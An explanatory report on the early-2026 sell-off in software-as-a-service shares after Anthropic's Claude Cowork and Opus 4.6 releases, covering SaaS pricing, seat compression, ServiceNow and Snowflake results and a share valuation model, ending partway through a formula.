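# Amodei and Dimon on whether AI could bankrupt software-as-a-service companies

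## What software-as-a-service companies sell and what protects them

On 5 May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at an event in New York that companies selling software as a service could lose market value or go bankrupt, depending on how they respond to AI. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, was on stage with him. Shares in such companies had been falling for months. Reuters' *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026) attributed the fall to investors expecting Anthropic to supplant these companies' businesses.

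Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and builds AI agents on them. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, often by operating other software. Claude Code writes and corrects code from instructions in plain English. Claude Cowork does office work, partly through programs that the customer already rents. For that reason, Fortune (2026) called Cowork a serious threat to the software companies Salesforce and Microsoft but "not a completely existential one".

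### Renting software instead of buying it

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that runs on the seller's computers and that customers rent over the internet, usually by subscription. Under the older arrangement, a company bought a licence once, installed the program on its own machines and kept staff to look after it. In the US standards agency's official definition (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*), the SaaS customer uses the application but does not manage the servers, storage or operating system underneath, and can change little in the application beyond some settings. A subscription to ServiceNow's software, for example, covers hosting, support, backups and future updates, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*.

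This suits the seller because its main technical cost, writing the program, barely depends on the number of customers. Each further customer adds only some computing and support costs. ServiceNow took $12.9 billion in subscription revenue in 2025 and spent $2.6 billion on delivering the service, a gross margin of 80%. Its customers typically sign for 12 to 36 months, pay a year at a time and generally cannot cancel before the term ends. The company reported a renewal rate of 98% in each year from 2023 to 2025. Amodei questioned the first of these advantages at Davos in January 2026, when he said, according to NewsX, that the need to spread a program's cost across millions of users "may start to be false".

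ServiceNow calculates its 98% renewal rate by contract value and leaves out changes in price or in the number of users. A customer that renews for less, for example with a third fewer users, therefore typically does not count as lost. The reduction would appear in revenue, but only gradually, because ServiceNow books most subscriptions evenly over their term. The company warns shareholders that a drop in new subscriptions or renewals may not show up in its results straight away.

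A company's profit can be much lower than its gross margin, even when that margin is 80%, because gross margin leaves out the cost of programmers, salespeople and administrators. After those costs, ServiceNow's operating profit for 2025 was $1.8 billion, or 14% of total revenue. Its free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and equipment) was much higher, at $4.6 billion, partly because about $2 billion of the year's expenses were shares granted to staff rather than cash. Cash flow matters more than profit in judging the risk of bankruptcy, because companies go bankrupt when they cannot pay what they owe.

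### Two ways of charging

Per-seat pricing means charging a customer for each person who uses the software. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of a company's customers and sales, charges this way. Its *Sales Pricing* lists the Core edition at $195 per user per month, Advanced at $395 and Max at $550, all billed annually.

Consumption pricing means charging for the computing or data processing a customer uses, whether a person or software uses it. Snowflake, which runs a platform for storing and analysing data, meters this use in credits. According to Snowflake's *Understanding compute cost*, the charge depends on how many "virtual warehouses" (sets of computing resources that run queries) a customer uses, how large they are and how long they run. Each step up in size roughly doubles the rate. *What Is a Snowflake Credit, and What Does It Cost in Dollars?*, a guide from the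 vendor Espresso AI, lists prices of about $2, $3 and $4 per credit for the three main editions, and a rate of four credits an hour for a medium-sized warehouse. Snowflake bills monthly, after the customer has used the credits.

Two invented customers show the difference, at list prices:

| | Per-seat: 200 salespeople on Salesforce Core | Consumption: one medium warehouse on Snowflake Enterprise |
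|---|---|---|
| What the seller counts | Users | Credits |
| Quantity | 200 users for 12 months | 4 credits × 8 hours × 22 working days = 704 credits |
| Price per unit | $195 per user per month | About $3 per credit |
| Invoice | $468,000 for the year | About $2,100 for the month, plus storage |

With per-seat pricing, the seller's revenue follows its customers' headcount, which helped sellers for most of the past two decades. Activant's *Software is Dead?!* (2026), an analysis by an investment firm, describes the usual formula as "land and expand": win a customer, then keep adding users. But revenue also falls when customers need fewer users. If AI agents let the first customer in the table manage with 150 salespeople, its bill falls by $117,000 a year, even if it relies on Salesforce as much as before. Snowflake charges by consumption, so an agent that queries it all night adds to the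 bill just as a human analyst would. The weakness of consumption pricing is that a customer can start using less at any time, without waiting for a renewal date.

### What ServiceNow and Snowflake sell

ServiceNow sells workflow software, which passes work between departments and tracks it. Its annual report gives the example of a new employee, who needs IT equipment and accounts, payroll setup, compliance checks and access to the building. ServiceNow's platform coordinates these jobs, monitors them and deals with exceptions, so the new employee doesn't have to contact each department. Other products handle IT faults, customer complaints, legal requests and purchasing in much the same way. The company had about 8,700 customers at the end of 2025, so the average customer paid it roughly $1.5 million a year in subscriptions.

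Subscriptions make up 97% of ServiceNow's revenue, and most of that depends on how many users each customer pays for. According to a University of Iowa report on the company, its workflow products are priced per user and made up 86% of its 2024 revenue. ServiceNow has also begun charging for usage of some AI and data products once a customer has used up the credits included in its subscription.

Snowflake sells a cloud data platform where customers combine data from different systems, query it and share it securely with others. *Snowflake Inc*, edgar.tools' digest of the company's filings, classes the business as consumption-based SaaS. Chief executive Sridhar Ramaswamy said on a February 2026 call that Snowflake had more than 13,300 customers, according to MarketBeat's transcript (2026). They spend roughly $340,000 a year each on average, less than ServiceNow's customers. Product revenue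 was $4.47 billion of the $4.68 billion total in the financial year to 31 January 2026, according to Snowflake's accounting note *Revenue, Accounts Receivable, Deferred Revenue, and Remaining Performance Obligations* (2026).

Customers can buy Snowflake on demand, month by month, or commit to an amount of capacity in advance. Those commitments make Snowflake and ServiceNow look more alike than they are. Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that the seller has not yet booked. ServiceNow had $28.2 billion of them at the end of December 2025, and Snowflake had about $9.8 billion a month later. In both cases, that is a little over two years of revenue at the current rate. Both companies expected to book 46% of it within twelve months.

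But ServiceNow books its share largely as time passes, whereas Snowflake's 46% is a forecast based on past usage. Snowflake books revenue as customers consume, and it lets some of them carry unused capacity into later periods, generally if they buy more at renewal. A change in usage should therefore affect Snowflake's revenue quickly. At ServiceNow, a change in demand can take a year or more to affect revenue fully.

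### Moats

A business with an 80% gross margin ought to attract imitators. Investors use the word "moat" for whatever stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits, and for software they usually mean about seven things. Amodei's warning was mainly about one of them, the difficulty of writing the code. He added that companies of any significant size also have other moats, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges*.

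Code that is hard to write protects a company because a rival needs money and years to match it. ServiceNow has been developing its software for two decades and spent almost $3 billion on research and development in 2025. But the difficulty of writing code may never have provided much of the protection. ServiceNow says its own market has "low barriers to entry", and it already counts software that customers build for themselves among its competitors. Writing the first version is also the smaller part of the expense, since Activant estimates that maintenance grows to more than 60% of software's lifetime cost.

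Switching costs are the money, time and risk a customer bears in moving to another product. The customer has to transfer its data, rebuild the procedures it set up in the old system and retrain its staff, while carrying on with its work. These costs protect ServiceNow's rivals when it tries to win their customers, and ServiceNow names those customers' reluctance to leave their current software as a risk to its growth.

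Activant's best historical case is Oracle, the database company. Free databases appeared in 1995 and 1996, but Oracle kept most of its large customers. Activant credits this to switching costs, trust and the bundling of the database with other applications. Oracle's revenue now runs at just under $70 billion a year. That is weak evidence that switching costs alone protected the company, because Oracle responded to the free databases by expanding heavily into applications, and much of its revenue comes from products other than the database.

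A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as the authoritative version of some information, such as its customers or its staff. If the payroll system and a manager's spreadsheet disagree about someone's salary, the organisation uses the figure in the payroll system. Other programs read from the database and write to it, so replacing it disrupts all of them. The company that operates it also gains some power over other software sellers. ServiceNow warns that operators of systems of record may try to stop its products from connecting to theirs, and that companies whose products connect to its platform could restrict access to data or charge for it. ServiceNow both holds this kind of power and is exposed to it, because its own products keep the record of a customer's IT equipment while many of its workflows depend on records held elsewhere.

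Proprietary data is information that a company has built up and that rivals cannot get. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, tells shareholders that the company's AI draws on the context of more than 85 billion workflows and seven trillion transactions. But much of the data a SaaS company stores belongs to its customers, who can take it with them. The European Union's Data Act sets requirements for this kind of portability, and ServiceNow lists the act among its legal risks.

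Integrations are connections between one program and others. The new-employee example needs links to payroll, IT systems and door controls, and someone has to repair a link whenever the software at either end changes. A single link is only a small obstacle to a competitor, but a large customer may have a great many, some to old systems that few people still understand.

Regulatory compliance protects established sellers because banks, hospitals and governments ask for proof of security before trusting a company with sensitive data. This proof can be SOC 2, an audit of how a company safeguards its customers' data, or FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Activant estimates that the manual paperwork for FedRAMP takes more than 1,000 hours. Even a company as large as ServiceNow says such approvals are often slow and subject to delay.

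Sales reach is the ability to present a product to large buyers and get it through their purchasing departments. ServiceNow's own sales organisation brought in 78% of its revenue in 2025, and consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte help sell and install the software. At the end of 2025, 603 customers had contracts worth more than $5 million a year, and deals of that size take many months and a lot of people. ServiceNow spent 33% of its 2025 revenue on sales and marketing, compared with 22% on research and development.

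## January to March 2026: Anthropic's releases and the first fall in software shares

Software shares were already falling when Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026. The usual benchmark is IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds a broad range of American software companies. It had peaked in September 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The speed of the fall and the reason investors gave for it changed in the new year.

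### Cowork and its plug-ins

Cowork is Claude Code for people who don't write code. The user gives it access to a folder and describes a job, and Claude makes a plan, then reads, edits and creates files until the job is done. Examples in Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) include turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses and drafting a report from scattered notes. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on launch day, in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, that only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it. Within eleven days Anthropic had opened it to $20 subscribers and to business customers.

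Early coverage focused on small companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, wrote in Fortune that Cowork could threaten dozens of start-ups. Investors were already selling shares in much larger companies. By 18 January, a Morgan Stanley index of 15 SaaS companies had lost 15% since the start of the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Platform Looks Like a Software Killer*. Cowork had been out for only five trading days by then, so it can't explain the whole loss. But the way Anthropic built it was also alarming. Amodei said at Davos that his staff had made it in a week and a half, almost entirely with Claude Opus, according to the transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*.

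On 30 January Anthropic added plug-ins to Cowork. Each plug-in is a bundle of files containing instructions for one kind of work, connections to the customer's other programs and ready-made commands. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* announced eleven of them, free to use and change, for work such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support. The sales plug-in connects Claude to a company's customer database, then researches prospects and prepares deals. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported that customers could adapt a plug-in by describing what they wanted in plain language.

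The legal plug-in was the one that frightened investors. The law firm Allens (2026) listed the plug-in's functions in February. It compares a contract with a company's own rules, clause by clause, and drafts changes where the two differ. It also sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements, checks compliance with privacy law and handles template responses.

Legal software could already do all of this, but the seller was new. Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers typically build them on models such as Claude, so one of their suppliers had now released a finished product of its own. Many large companies also pay for Claude already, so their lawyers could try the plug-in without buying anything else. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, said that some existing products offered little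 beyond "glorified prompts". The list of eleven plug-ins suggested that Anthropic could compete with sellers in other fields in the same way.

### What the $285 billion covers

Anthropic's announcement of the plug-ins, including the legal one, is dated Friday, 30 January. Software shares crashed the following Tuesday, 3 February. Press reports tended to shorten that gap. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, dated the legal plug-in to 2 February, and Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* dated it to the Tuesday. Perhaps few investors noticed the announcement before the weekend, but either way the crash was not an immediate reaction to plainly bad news.

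Investors first sold shares in companies that provide legal services or data, including Thomson Reuters, LegalZoom, Experian and the London Stock Exchange Group, and the selling then spread to the rest of the software sector, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had its worst day on record. The episode got its name the same day, when Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the share-trading desk of the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'" and described clients who were selling at any price. People also used the name "Software-mageddon" for a while.

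The $285 billion figure covers that Tuesday alone. 5paisa's *$285 Billion Wiped Out After Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff* (2026) describes it as the loss across American software, legal-data and financial-services shares, so it covers more than SaaS. A group of software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 6% that day, and financial-services shares fell almost 7%.

Three days later, a Fortune headline gave a much larger figure without the dates it covered: *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026). The day before, Nolan's colleague Edwards (2026) had written in *The ‘dumb money’ steps in as traders lose $1 trillion* that as much as $1 trillion disappeared in a single day. The Reuters reporters Singh and Ahmed gave the correct period. They wrote that the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost about $1 trillion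 in the seven trading days since 28 January.

It also means the trillion-dollar loss began two days before Anthropic published the plug-ins. On 29 January Microsoft fell 10%, after reporting slower growth in cloud sales that drew attention to its heavy spending on AI. Microsoft is the largest company in that part of the index, so a good share of the loss came from a different worry, that AI costs too much, although Fortune's headline attributed all of it to Claude.

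A few days later the total had doubled to $2 trillion. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, wrote that the whole loss occurred in the previous week, but the JPMorgan analysts he quoted measured it from the sector's peak, during a twelve-month decline of 34%.

| Loss | Shares counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | US software, legal data and financial services | 3 February | 5paisa |
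| About $1 trillion | Software and services companies in the S&P 500 | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | From the peak to early February | JPMorgan, quoted by Edwards |

These are losses in market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The software companies did not pay out this money, and a company with cash can keep operating after its share price halves.

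### Opus 4.6 and the partial recovery

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 5 February. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users could now have several agents work on parts of a project at once, and Claude could edit PowerPoint slides as well as Excel spreadsheets. The company aimed part of the launch at banks and investment firms. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows the model's first attempt at assessing a possible takeover target, a task the company says would typically take a senior analyst two to three weeks.

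This time companies that sell financial data were hit hardest. Nolan reported that FactSet fell 10% and that the credit-rating companies S&P Global and Moody's also fell sharply. Investors had applied Tuesday's reasoning to another industry: if Claude can search company filings and write the analysis, a bank may need fewer of the tools its analysts use for this. Anthropic's published results were more modest than the share prices implied. Opus 4.6 scored 60.7% on an outside test of research in company filings, the best result of any model. That still left plenty for an analyst to correct, and Anthropic told customers to keep checking the output.

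Software shares recovered 2% on the Friday, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), but then kept falling. By mid-February, shares in the tax-software company Intuit had fallen 40% since the start of the year, and those in the personnel-software company Workday had fallen 33%, according to a Bloomberg report on Advisor Perspectives (2026). IGV reached its low on 23 February, 35% below its September peak. Bets against software shares were then at their highest in 17 years. Hedge funds began to reverse those bets, which helps explain why prices rose in March, though the questions about AI remained largely unresolved.

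By 18 March IGV had risen about 10% from the low but was still down roughly 20% for the year, according to Invezz's *Has the software selloff bottomed out?* (2026). Because the rise followed a 35% fall, it brought the fund back to only about 71.5% of its value before the fall. Together, these figures imply that IGV had lost about a tenth of its value between September and New Year, before Cowork existed.

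The recovery faltered on 24 March, when software shares fell sharply again after news about Anthropic and Amazon, according to Oninvest's *Echoes of the 'software apocalypse'*. In an article published the next day, Kahn put them about 8% below their level at the end of January. An index of North American software shares had already dropped 15% during January, its worst month since October 2008.

IGV had its worst quarter since 2008 from January to March, Kumaresan reported in *IGV ETF Logs Worst Quarter Since 2008 Crisis* (2026). Of 99 SaaS companies that the investment bank First Analysis follows, 52 fell more than 30% in the quarter, including Snowflake, and only five rose, according to Banyan Hill's *Software Isn’t Dead Yet* (2026). The average loss was 24%, compared with 4.6% for the S&P 500. On 9 April IGV closed at its lowest since November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps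 Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026), so by then it had lost all of its March recovery.

### Three routes from AI to lost revenue

Investors had three different mechanisms in mind, and often ran them together.

In the simplest route, an AI does the task itself. A legal department that pays for contract-review software starts giving its contracts to Claude, then cancels the subscription. This route, which the legal plug-in brought to mind, most threatens products that do little beyond one job. It explains the fall in Thomson Reuters shares less well, because supplying a database of case law is a different service from reviewing contracts. The legal-technology consultant Richard Tromans pointed out that most companies selling basic contract review are not publicly traded. Investors who wanted to bet against them therefore had to sell other shares.

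Alternatively, customers could have AI write their own software from a description in ordinary language, which programmers call "vibe coding". A company could then replace a rented product with one made to fit its own procedures, or threaten to do so when the contract comes up for renewal. Amodei took this idea to an extreme in his Davos remark about the cost of code, when he imagined spending a few cents on an app for a single meeting.

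The remaining route is that customers need fewer seats. For example, agents might let the hypothetical Salesforce customer manage with 150 salespeople instead of 200. Analysts called this "seat compression". Billy Fitzsimmons of the investment bank Piper Sandler cited it, along with vibe coding, when he downgraded three software companies on 2 February, the day before the crash.

Seat compression matters because it can happen even if the software companies' defenders are right. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said investors had misjudged the situation because agents will use existing software to do their work. Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for business customers, similarly told Axios that Claude works with a company's other systems and could even increase their use. In that arrangement, employees work in Claude while the older software runs behind it, still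 necessary but with fewer people logging in.

The arithmetic is unkind to the seller. Take a customer with 1,000 seats at $100 a month:

- Before: 1,000 seats × $100 × 12 months = $1,200,000 a year.
- After agents cut the seats to 700: 700 × $100 × 12 = $840,000 a year.
- Price needed to stand still: $1,200,000 ÷ 700 ÷ 12 = about $143 a month, a rise of 43%.

The percentage rise in price must be larger than the percentage cut in seats because the lost revenue is spread over fewer seats. If a customer gives up a fraction *c* of its seats, the seller must raise the price of the rest by *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) to keep its revenue the same. A 10% cut requires an 11% rise, and a cut of half requires the price to double. The seller could instead leave the seat price alone and charge separately for the agents, but it would then have to charge this customer $360,000 a year for a product the customer might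 prefer to buy from Anthropic.

A seller would feel this gradually. If all its customers are on three-year contracts, a third of them renew each year, and every one cuts its seats by 30% at renewal, the seller loses about 10% of its present revenue each year for three years. Analysts expected the SaaS companies in the First Analysis group to grow by about 13% in both 2026 and 2027, so even this rather severe case would leave revenue nearly flat. That wouldn't bankrupt a company with healthy margins, though it could hurt one that had borrowed on the assumption of growth.

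Share prices can fall much further than revenue because investors pay a multiple of the next year's expected profit, and that multiple depends on the growth they expect in later years. Software companies traded at about 39 times expected profit in early 2025 and about 21 times by February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Investing Pulse. If profit forecasts had stayed the same, that change would have cut prices by 46%. In March, the investment adviser Goelzer's *Software Companies May Have to Rewrite Their Future* (2026) noted that analysts were still raising their profit forecasts for many software companies. Investors had therefore lowered their expectations for later years even though the near-term outlook had improved slightly.

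Thomas Shipp, who heads equity research at the brokerage LPL Financial, told Bloomberg that the range of possible growth for software companies had widened, which made it harder to judge a fair price for their shares. Buyers who can't tell which companies will survive may sensibly avoid all of them for a while, which would make shares fall across the sector even if only a few companies were in real danger.

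### Whether customers were leaving

There was almost no evidence in these months that customers were leaving. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026) of S&P Global Market Intelligence that he saw no real sign of corporations dropping large SaaS companies for programs they made with AI. In the same interview he criticised the sector's slowing growth and its habit of paying staff in shares, so he was not promoting it. On 10 March Deutsche Bank recommended software shares, arguing that no major software company's forecast for 2026 showed AI reducing revenue, according to AI Investing Pulse. This is weaker evidence because the companies write those forecasts themselves.

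Even in legal departments, where the panic started, software buyers were still working out whether to switch. None of those Bloomberg interviewed described cancelling a product. Sheena Ferrari, who has run legal operations at three technology companies, said she would have to hire someone to set the plug-in up properly, and that specialised products connect better with other software. Jenn McCarron, formerly of Netflix, thought some of the plug-in's functions were ahead of what large legal departments had, but said Cowork helps individual employees and doesn't do the job of a shared system. The research firm Gartner also expected Cowork to disrupt individual tasks but not to replace the applications that run critical operations.

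Two weaknesses did appear in the numbers, and both predated Cowork. SaaS companies had grown by about 30% a year during the pandemic, but that rate then dropped quickly, reached its low in early 2025 and had barely recovered since. According to Struta, one reason was that IT departments were putting much of their new money into AI. None of the three routes describes this way of losing revenue to AI, in which the customer stays and renews but buys less additional software.

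The other weakness was in seats. Large companies were cutting staff, which Wick called an additional problem for anyone who charges per user. Goelzer also observed that growth in seats had begun to slow along with hiring. Of the three routes, seat compression had the most evidence behind it by March. But companies cut seats both when they lay people off to save money and when they replace them with agents, and neither source separates the two causes.

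Results for the last quarter of 2025 were similarly mixed. By early February, every software company in the S&P 500 that had reported had beaten expectations for profit, but 71% had beaten them for revenue, compared with 85% of technology companies as a whole. Revenue at the SaaS companies that First Analysis follows had grown by 17% over the previous year, a respectable rate and far higher than one would expect if the industry's customers were leaving.

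Lenders were also worried, which is more relevant to bankruptcy than a fall in share prices. Many private software companies have borrowed from investment funds that lend directly to businesses. During 2025, the asset manager Apollo cut the software share of its direct-lending funds almost by half, from about 20%. By February 2026, the lenders Arcmont and Hayfin had hired consultants to look for vulnerable companies among their investments. These steps were also precautions, and none of the reports mentions a borrower that had missed a payment because of AI.

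The absence of customer departures is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it was still early. Goldman Sachs' chief US share strategist, Ben Snider, said in February that good short-term results would often not be enough to disprove a long-term risk. Contracts also delay departures, so a customer that signed for three years in December 2025 could decide in February to leave but keep paying until December 2028.

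## ServiceNow and Snowflake to early May 2026: falling shares and growing revenue

When Amodei gave his warning on 5 May, ServiceNow shares had already fallen 39% since the start of the year and Snowflake shares 35%. Thomson Reuters was down 28% and Microsoft 15%. Yahoo Finance's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns some software companies will 'completely go bust'* (2026) reported these falls together with the warning, but they came before it, so the warning can't have caused them. ServiceNow and Snowflake had already suffered the milder of the two outcomes he warned of, a loss of market value.

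Their revenue kept growing all the while. The two companies published three quarterly reports between them in this period:

| Report | Growth in main revenue over a year | Forecast growth for the full year | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, 28 January | 21% | 20.5% to 21% | Down 11% the next day |
| Snowflake, 25 February | 30% | 27% | Little changed the next day |
| ServiceNow, 22 April | 22% | 22% to 22.5% | Down 17% |

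"Main revenue" here is subscription revenue at ServiceNow and product revenue at Snowflake.

### ServiceNow's January report

ServiceNow earned $3.47 billion in subscription revenue in the last quarter of 2025, more than it had forecast. ServiceNow (2026) predicted subscription revenue of $15.53 billion to $15.57 billion for 2026. Contracted revenue due within twelve months had risen 25%, so customers were not leaving in large numbers.

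The shares fell 11% the next day anyway. Chauhan (2026), in *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over*, reported that the forecast was above Wall Street's estimates. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow’s stock slides on iffy subscription revenue forecast* (2026) described it as slightly below estimates. They may have used different estimates. Microsoft fell 10% the same day, and the German software company SAP fell more than 16% after its forecast disappointed analysts, so some investors were probably selling software shares as a group.

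A more specific reason for disappointment in the release was that about one percentage point of the forecast growth came from Moveworks, an AI company that ServiceNow had bought in December. Subscriptions had grown by 20.5% in 2025. At unchanged exchange rates, ServiceNow expected them to grow by 19.5% to 20% in 2026, or 18.5% to 19% without Moveworks. Gina Mastantuono, the chief financial officer, said the company had never been more confident in its organic growth, meaning growth without acquisitions, although she forecast that it would slow by almost two points.

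That is a small slowdown for a company of this size, and AI need not be the cause. But investors were looking for early signs of harm from AI, and they would expect a slowdown to be the first.

### Was Snowflake's February forecast weak?

Snowflake shares had fallen about 25% in 2026 by 4 February, three weeks before the company reported its results. Sparks (2026), in *Here's 1 AI Stock Down About 25% Already in 2026*, said investors were concerned about slower growth and continuing losses. Product revenue had grown by 32% in the quarter to July 2025 and 29% in the next, according to CRN's *Snowflake Enters Fiscal Year 2027*. The shares recovered a little after 4 February, but fell 9.1% on 23 February. Barchart attributed that drop to continuing worry about AI and to President Trump's plan to raise global tariffs to 15%, which also pushed down the main share indexes.

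The results two days later were good. Product revenue for the quarter to the end of January rose 30% to $1.23 billion, and contracted revenue not yet booked rose 42%, according to Snowflake (2026). The company also reported a net revenue retention rate of 125%. This means that the customers it had two years earlier spent a quarter more in the second of those years than in the first, counting those who left as spending nothing.

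Snowflake forecast $5.66 billion of product revenue for the year to January 2027. Some reports treated this as weak. Schisgall (2026), in *Snowflake Posts Higher 4Q Profit, Revenue*, compared it with an analysts' target of $5.79 billion, and compared the forecast for the next quarter, about $1.26 billion, with a target of $1.31 billion. Singh (2026) of Reuters gave much lower estimates, $5.50 billion and $1.23 billion, and so reported that both forecasts beat expectations.

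Singh is almost certainly right. Schisgall seems to have compared a forecast for product revenue with an estimate for total revenue, which also includes consulting and other services. Stocktwits' *SNOW Shares Slip After-Hours On Guidance That Failed To Stoke Investor Sentiment* also gives the $1.31 billion figure, but identifies it as the estimate for Snowflake's total revenue. The $5.79 billion looks like a total too. Product revenue was about 95.5% of Snowflake's total in the previous year, and 95.5% of $5.79 billion is $5.53 billion, close to Singh's figure.

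Other coverage agrees with Singh. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Posts Strong Sales Growth Outlook, Easing AI Fears* (2026) called the outlook strong and quoted a Bank of America analyst who ranked the growth among the best in all software. The 27% forecast was weak only in that it was below 30%. About one percentage point of the 27% came from buying Observe, which makes software that monitors other software, according to TIKR's *Snowflake Stock Ticks Higher On Revenue Beat and Record Customer Growth*.

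The shares fell 2% to 3% on the evening of the results, rose 4% the next morning and then settled 0.4% below the previous close. That left them down 21.9% for the year. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Singh that investors were sceptical of every software company at the time.

### The two falls in April

On Thursday 9 April, ServiceNow shares fell nearly 8% and Snowflake shares fell 12% during trading. Suresh (2026), in *NOW, SNOW, ZS, INTU Stocks Plummet*, reported that analysts blamed Anthropic's announcement of a $30 billion revenue run rate and its release of Claude Managed Agents, which lets developers build their own agents faster.

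A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $30 billion means Anthropic was taking in about $2.5 billion a month. The annual figure is nearly twice the subscription revenue ServiceNow expected for 2026. Ben Reitzes, head of technology research at Melius, called Anthropic's run rate "staggering" and advised investors to avoid SaaS altogether. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, expected many software companies to lose out, but not all, and was keeping his holdings small until market sentiment steadied.

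The run rate is poor evidence that software companies were losing business, because the large sums customers were spending on Claude could have come from wage budgets or new AI budgets. Some of the money came from software companies. Snowflake had signed a multi-year, $200 million deal to build Anthropic's models into its platform, and ServiceNow uses Claude in its products. Managed Agents is closer to a direct threat, at least to ServiceNow, which sells ready-made agents for work such as IT support.

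Reports differed on what triggered the fall. Ranasinghe (2026), in *US Software Stocks Tumbled After Anthropic Held Mythos*, linked it to Anthropic's decision to limit its Claude Mythos model to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Benzinga's *SaaS Stock Meltdown* (2026) mentioned new models from both Anthropic and Meta. All of these explanations involve AI, but each journalist chose which news to cite after seeing the fall, and nobody can tell from a day's prices which news moved the shares.

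Snowflake fell further than ServiceNow, which is odd because Snowflake charges by consumption. If investors had been worried mainly about seats, ServiceNow should have fallen further. They seem to have sold anything they considered software, and the more volatile shares fell most. An index of the software companies in the S&P 500 lost only 3.1% that day, though it was already down nearly 26% for the year.

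On 22 April, ServiceNow (2026) reported that its subscription revenue for January to March had grown by 22%, again above its forecast, and it raised its forecast for the year by about $200 million. Its shares then fell a second time, by 17%, which Quartz (2026) attributed to delayed deals in the Middle East and the cost of buying Armis, a cybersecurity company.

ServiceNow now expected subscription revenue to grow by 20.5% to 21% in 2026 at unchanged exchange rates, one percentage point more than it had forecast in January. Armis, which the company had bought two days earlier, accounted for about 1.25 points of that growth. Without Armis, the forecast would have fallen by about a quarter of a point.

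ServiceNow attributed this to fighting in the Middle East, which had delayed several large contracts and taken about 0.75 points off growth in the quarter. The company assumed there would be more delays. The contracts were for software that customers run on their own machines, and a war is a believable reason for putting them off.

The forecast for contracted revenue is harder to dismiss. Contracted revenue due within twelve months had grown by 21% at the end of March, at unchanged exchange rates. ServiceNow forecast growth of 19.5% for the end of June, including about 1.25 points from Armis. Without Armis, that implies a slowdown of almost three points in three months. ServiceNow didn't say in its release how much of this came from the Middle East, from the business maturing normally or from customers holding back because of AI.

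Almost all of ServiceNow's 39% fall in 2026 up to 5 May came on four days. The shares lost 11% on 29 January, after results, 7% on 3 February (the day of the "SaaSpocalypse", according to Fortune (2026)), nearly 8% on 9 April and 17% after the April results. These losses compound to about 37%, so gains and losses on the other trading days nearly cancelled out. The 37% is approximate because two of the four figures use prices from during the day. The two falls that followed results compound to 26%, and the other two to about 14%.

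Snowflake's fall was different because much of it came between quarterly reports. The shares lost a further 17% between 26 February and 5 May, mostly on 9 April. Snowflake (2026) reported after the warning that its product revenue had been growing by 34% during those months. Growth was speeding up when investors sold in April, but they could not have known that yet.

### How a price can fall by a third while revenue grows

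A share is a claim on all the cash a company will produce, most of it many years away. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Suppose a company will produce $100 of cash next year, and that this amount will grow by 5% every year after that. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10% a year, which is called the discount rate. They would pay $90.91 today for $100 due in a year, because $90.91 grows to $100 at 10%. For cash due in two years they have to take off 10% growth twice, and so on:

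| Year | Cash produced | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $90.91 |
| 2 | $105.00 | $86.78 |
| 3 | $110.25 | $82.83 |

Each value is about 4.5% smaller than the one before, since the cash grows by 5% but the discount grows by 10%. The values shrink steadily towards zero, so they add up to a finite total even if the company lasts for ever. With next year's cash flow *C*, discount rate *r* and growth *g*, that total is:

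Value = *C* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

The company's value here is 100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $2,000. About 63% of that comes from cash it will produce more than ten years from now.

If investors decide that growth will be 2% instead of 5%, next year's cash is still $100, but the company is worth 100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = $1,250. That is a fall of 37.5%, close to the falls in ServiceNow's and Snowflake's shares. Investors still expect the company's cash to grow every year, but they now expect about $120 in the tenth year instead of $155. The price falls at once because it depends on the cash investors expect in every later year.

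Amodei's warning was about bankruptcy, so the model also needs a chance of failure. Call it *h*: in any year, the company may fail before it produces that year's cash, and its shareholders then get nothing, that year or ever again. The chance that it survives a year is 1 − *h*. Investors can expect *C*(1 − *h*) next year, on average. For the year after, the cash has grown by *g*, but the company must also survive a second time. Adding up all the years as before gives:

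Value = *C*(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *r* − (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*))

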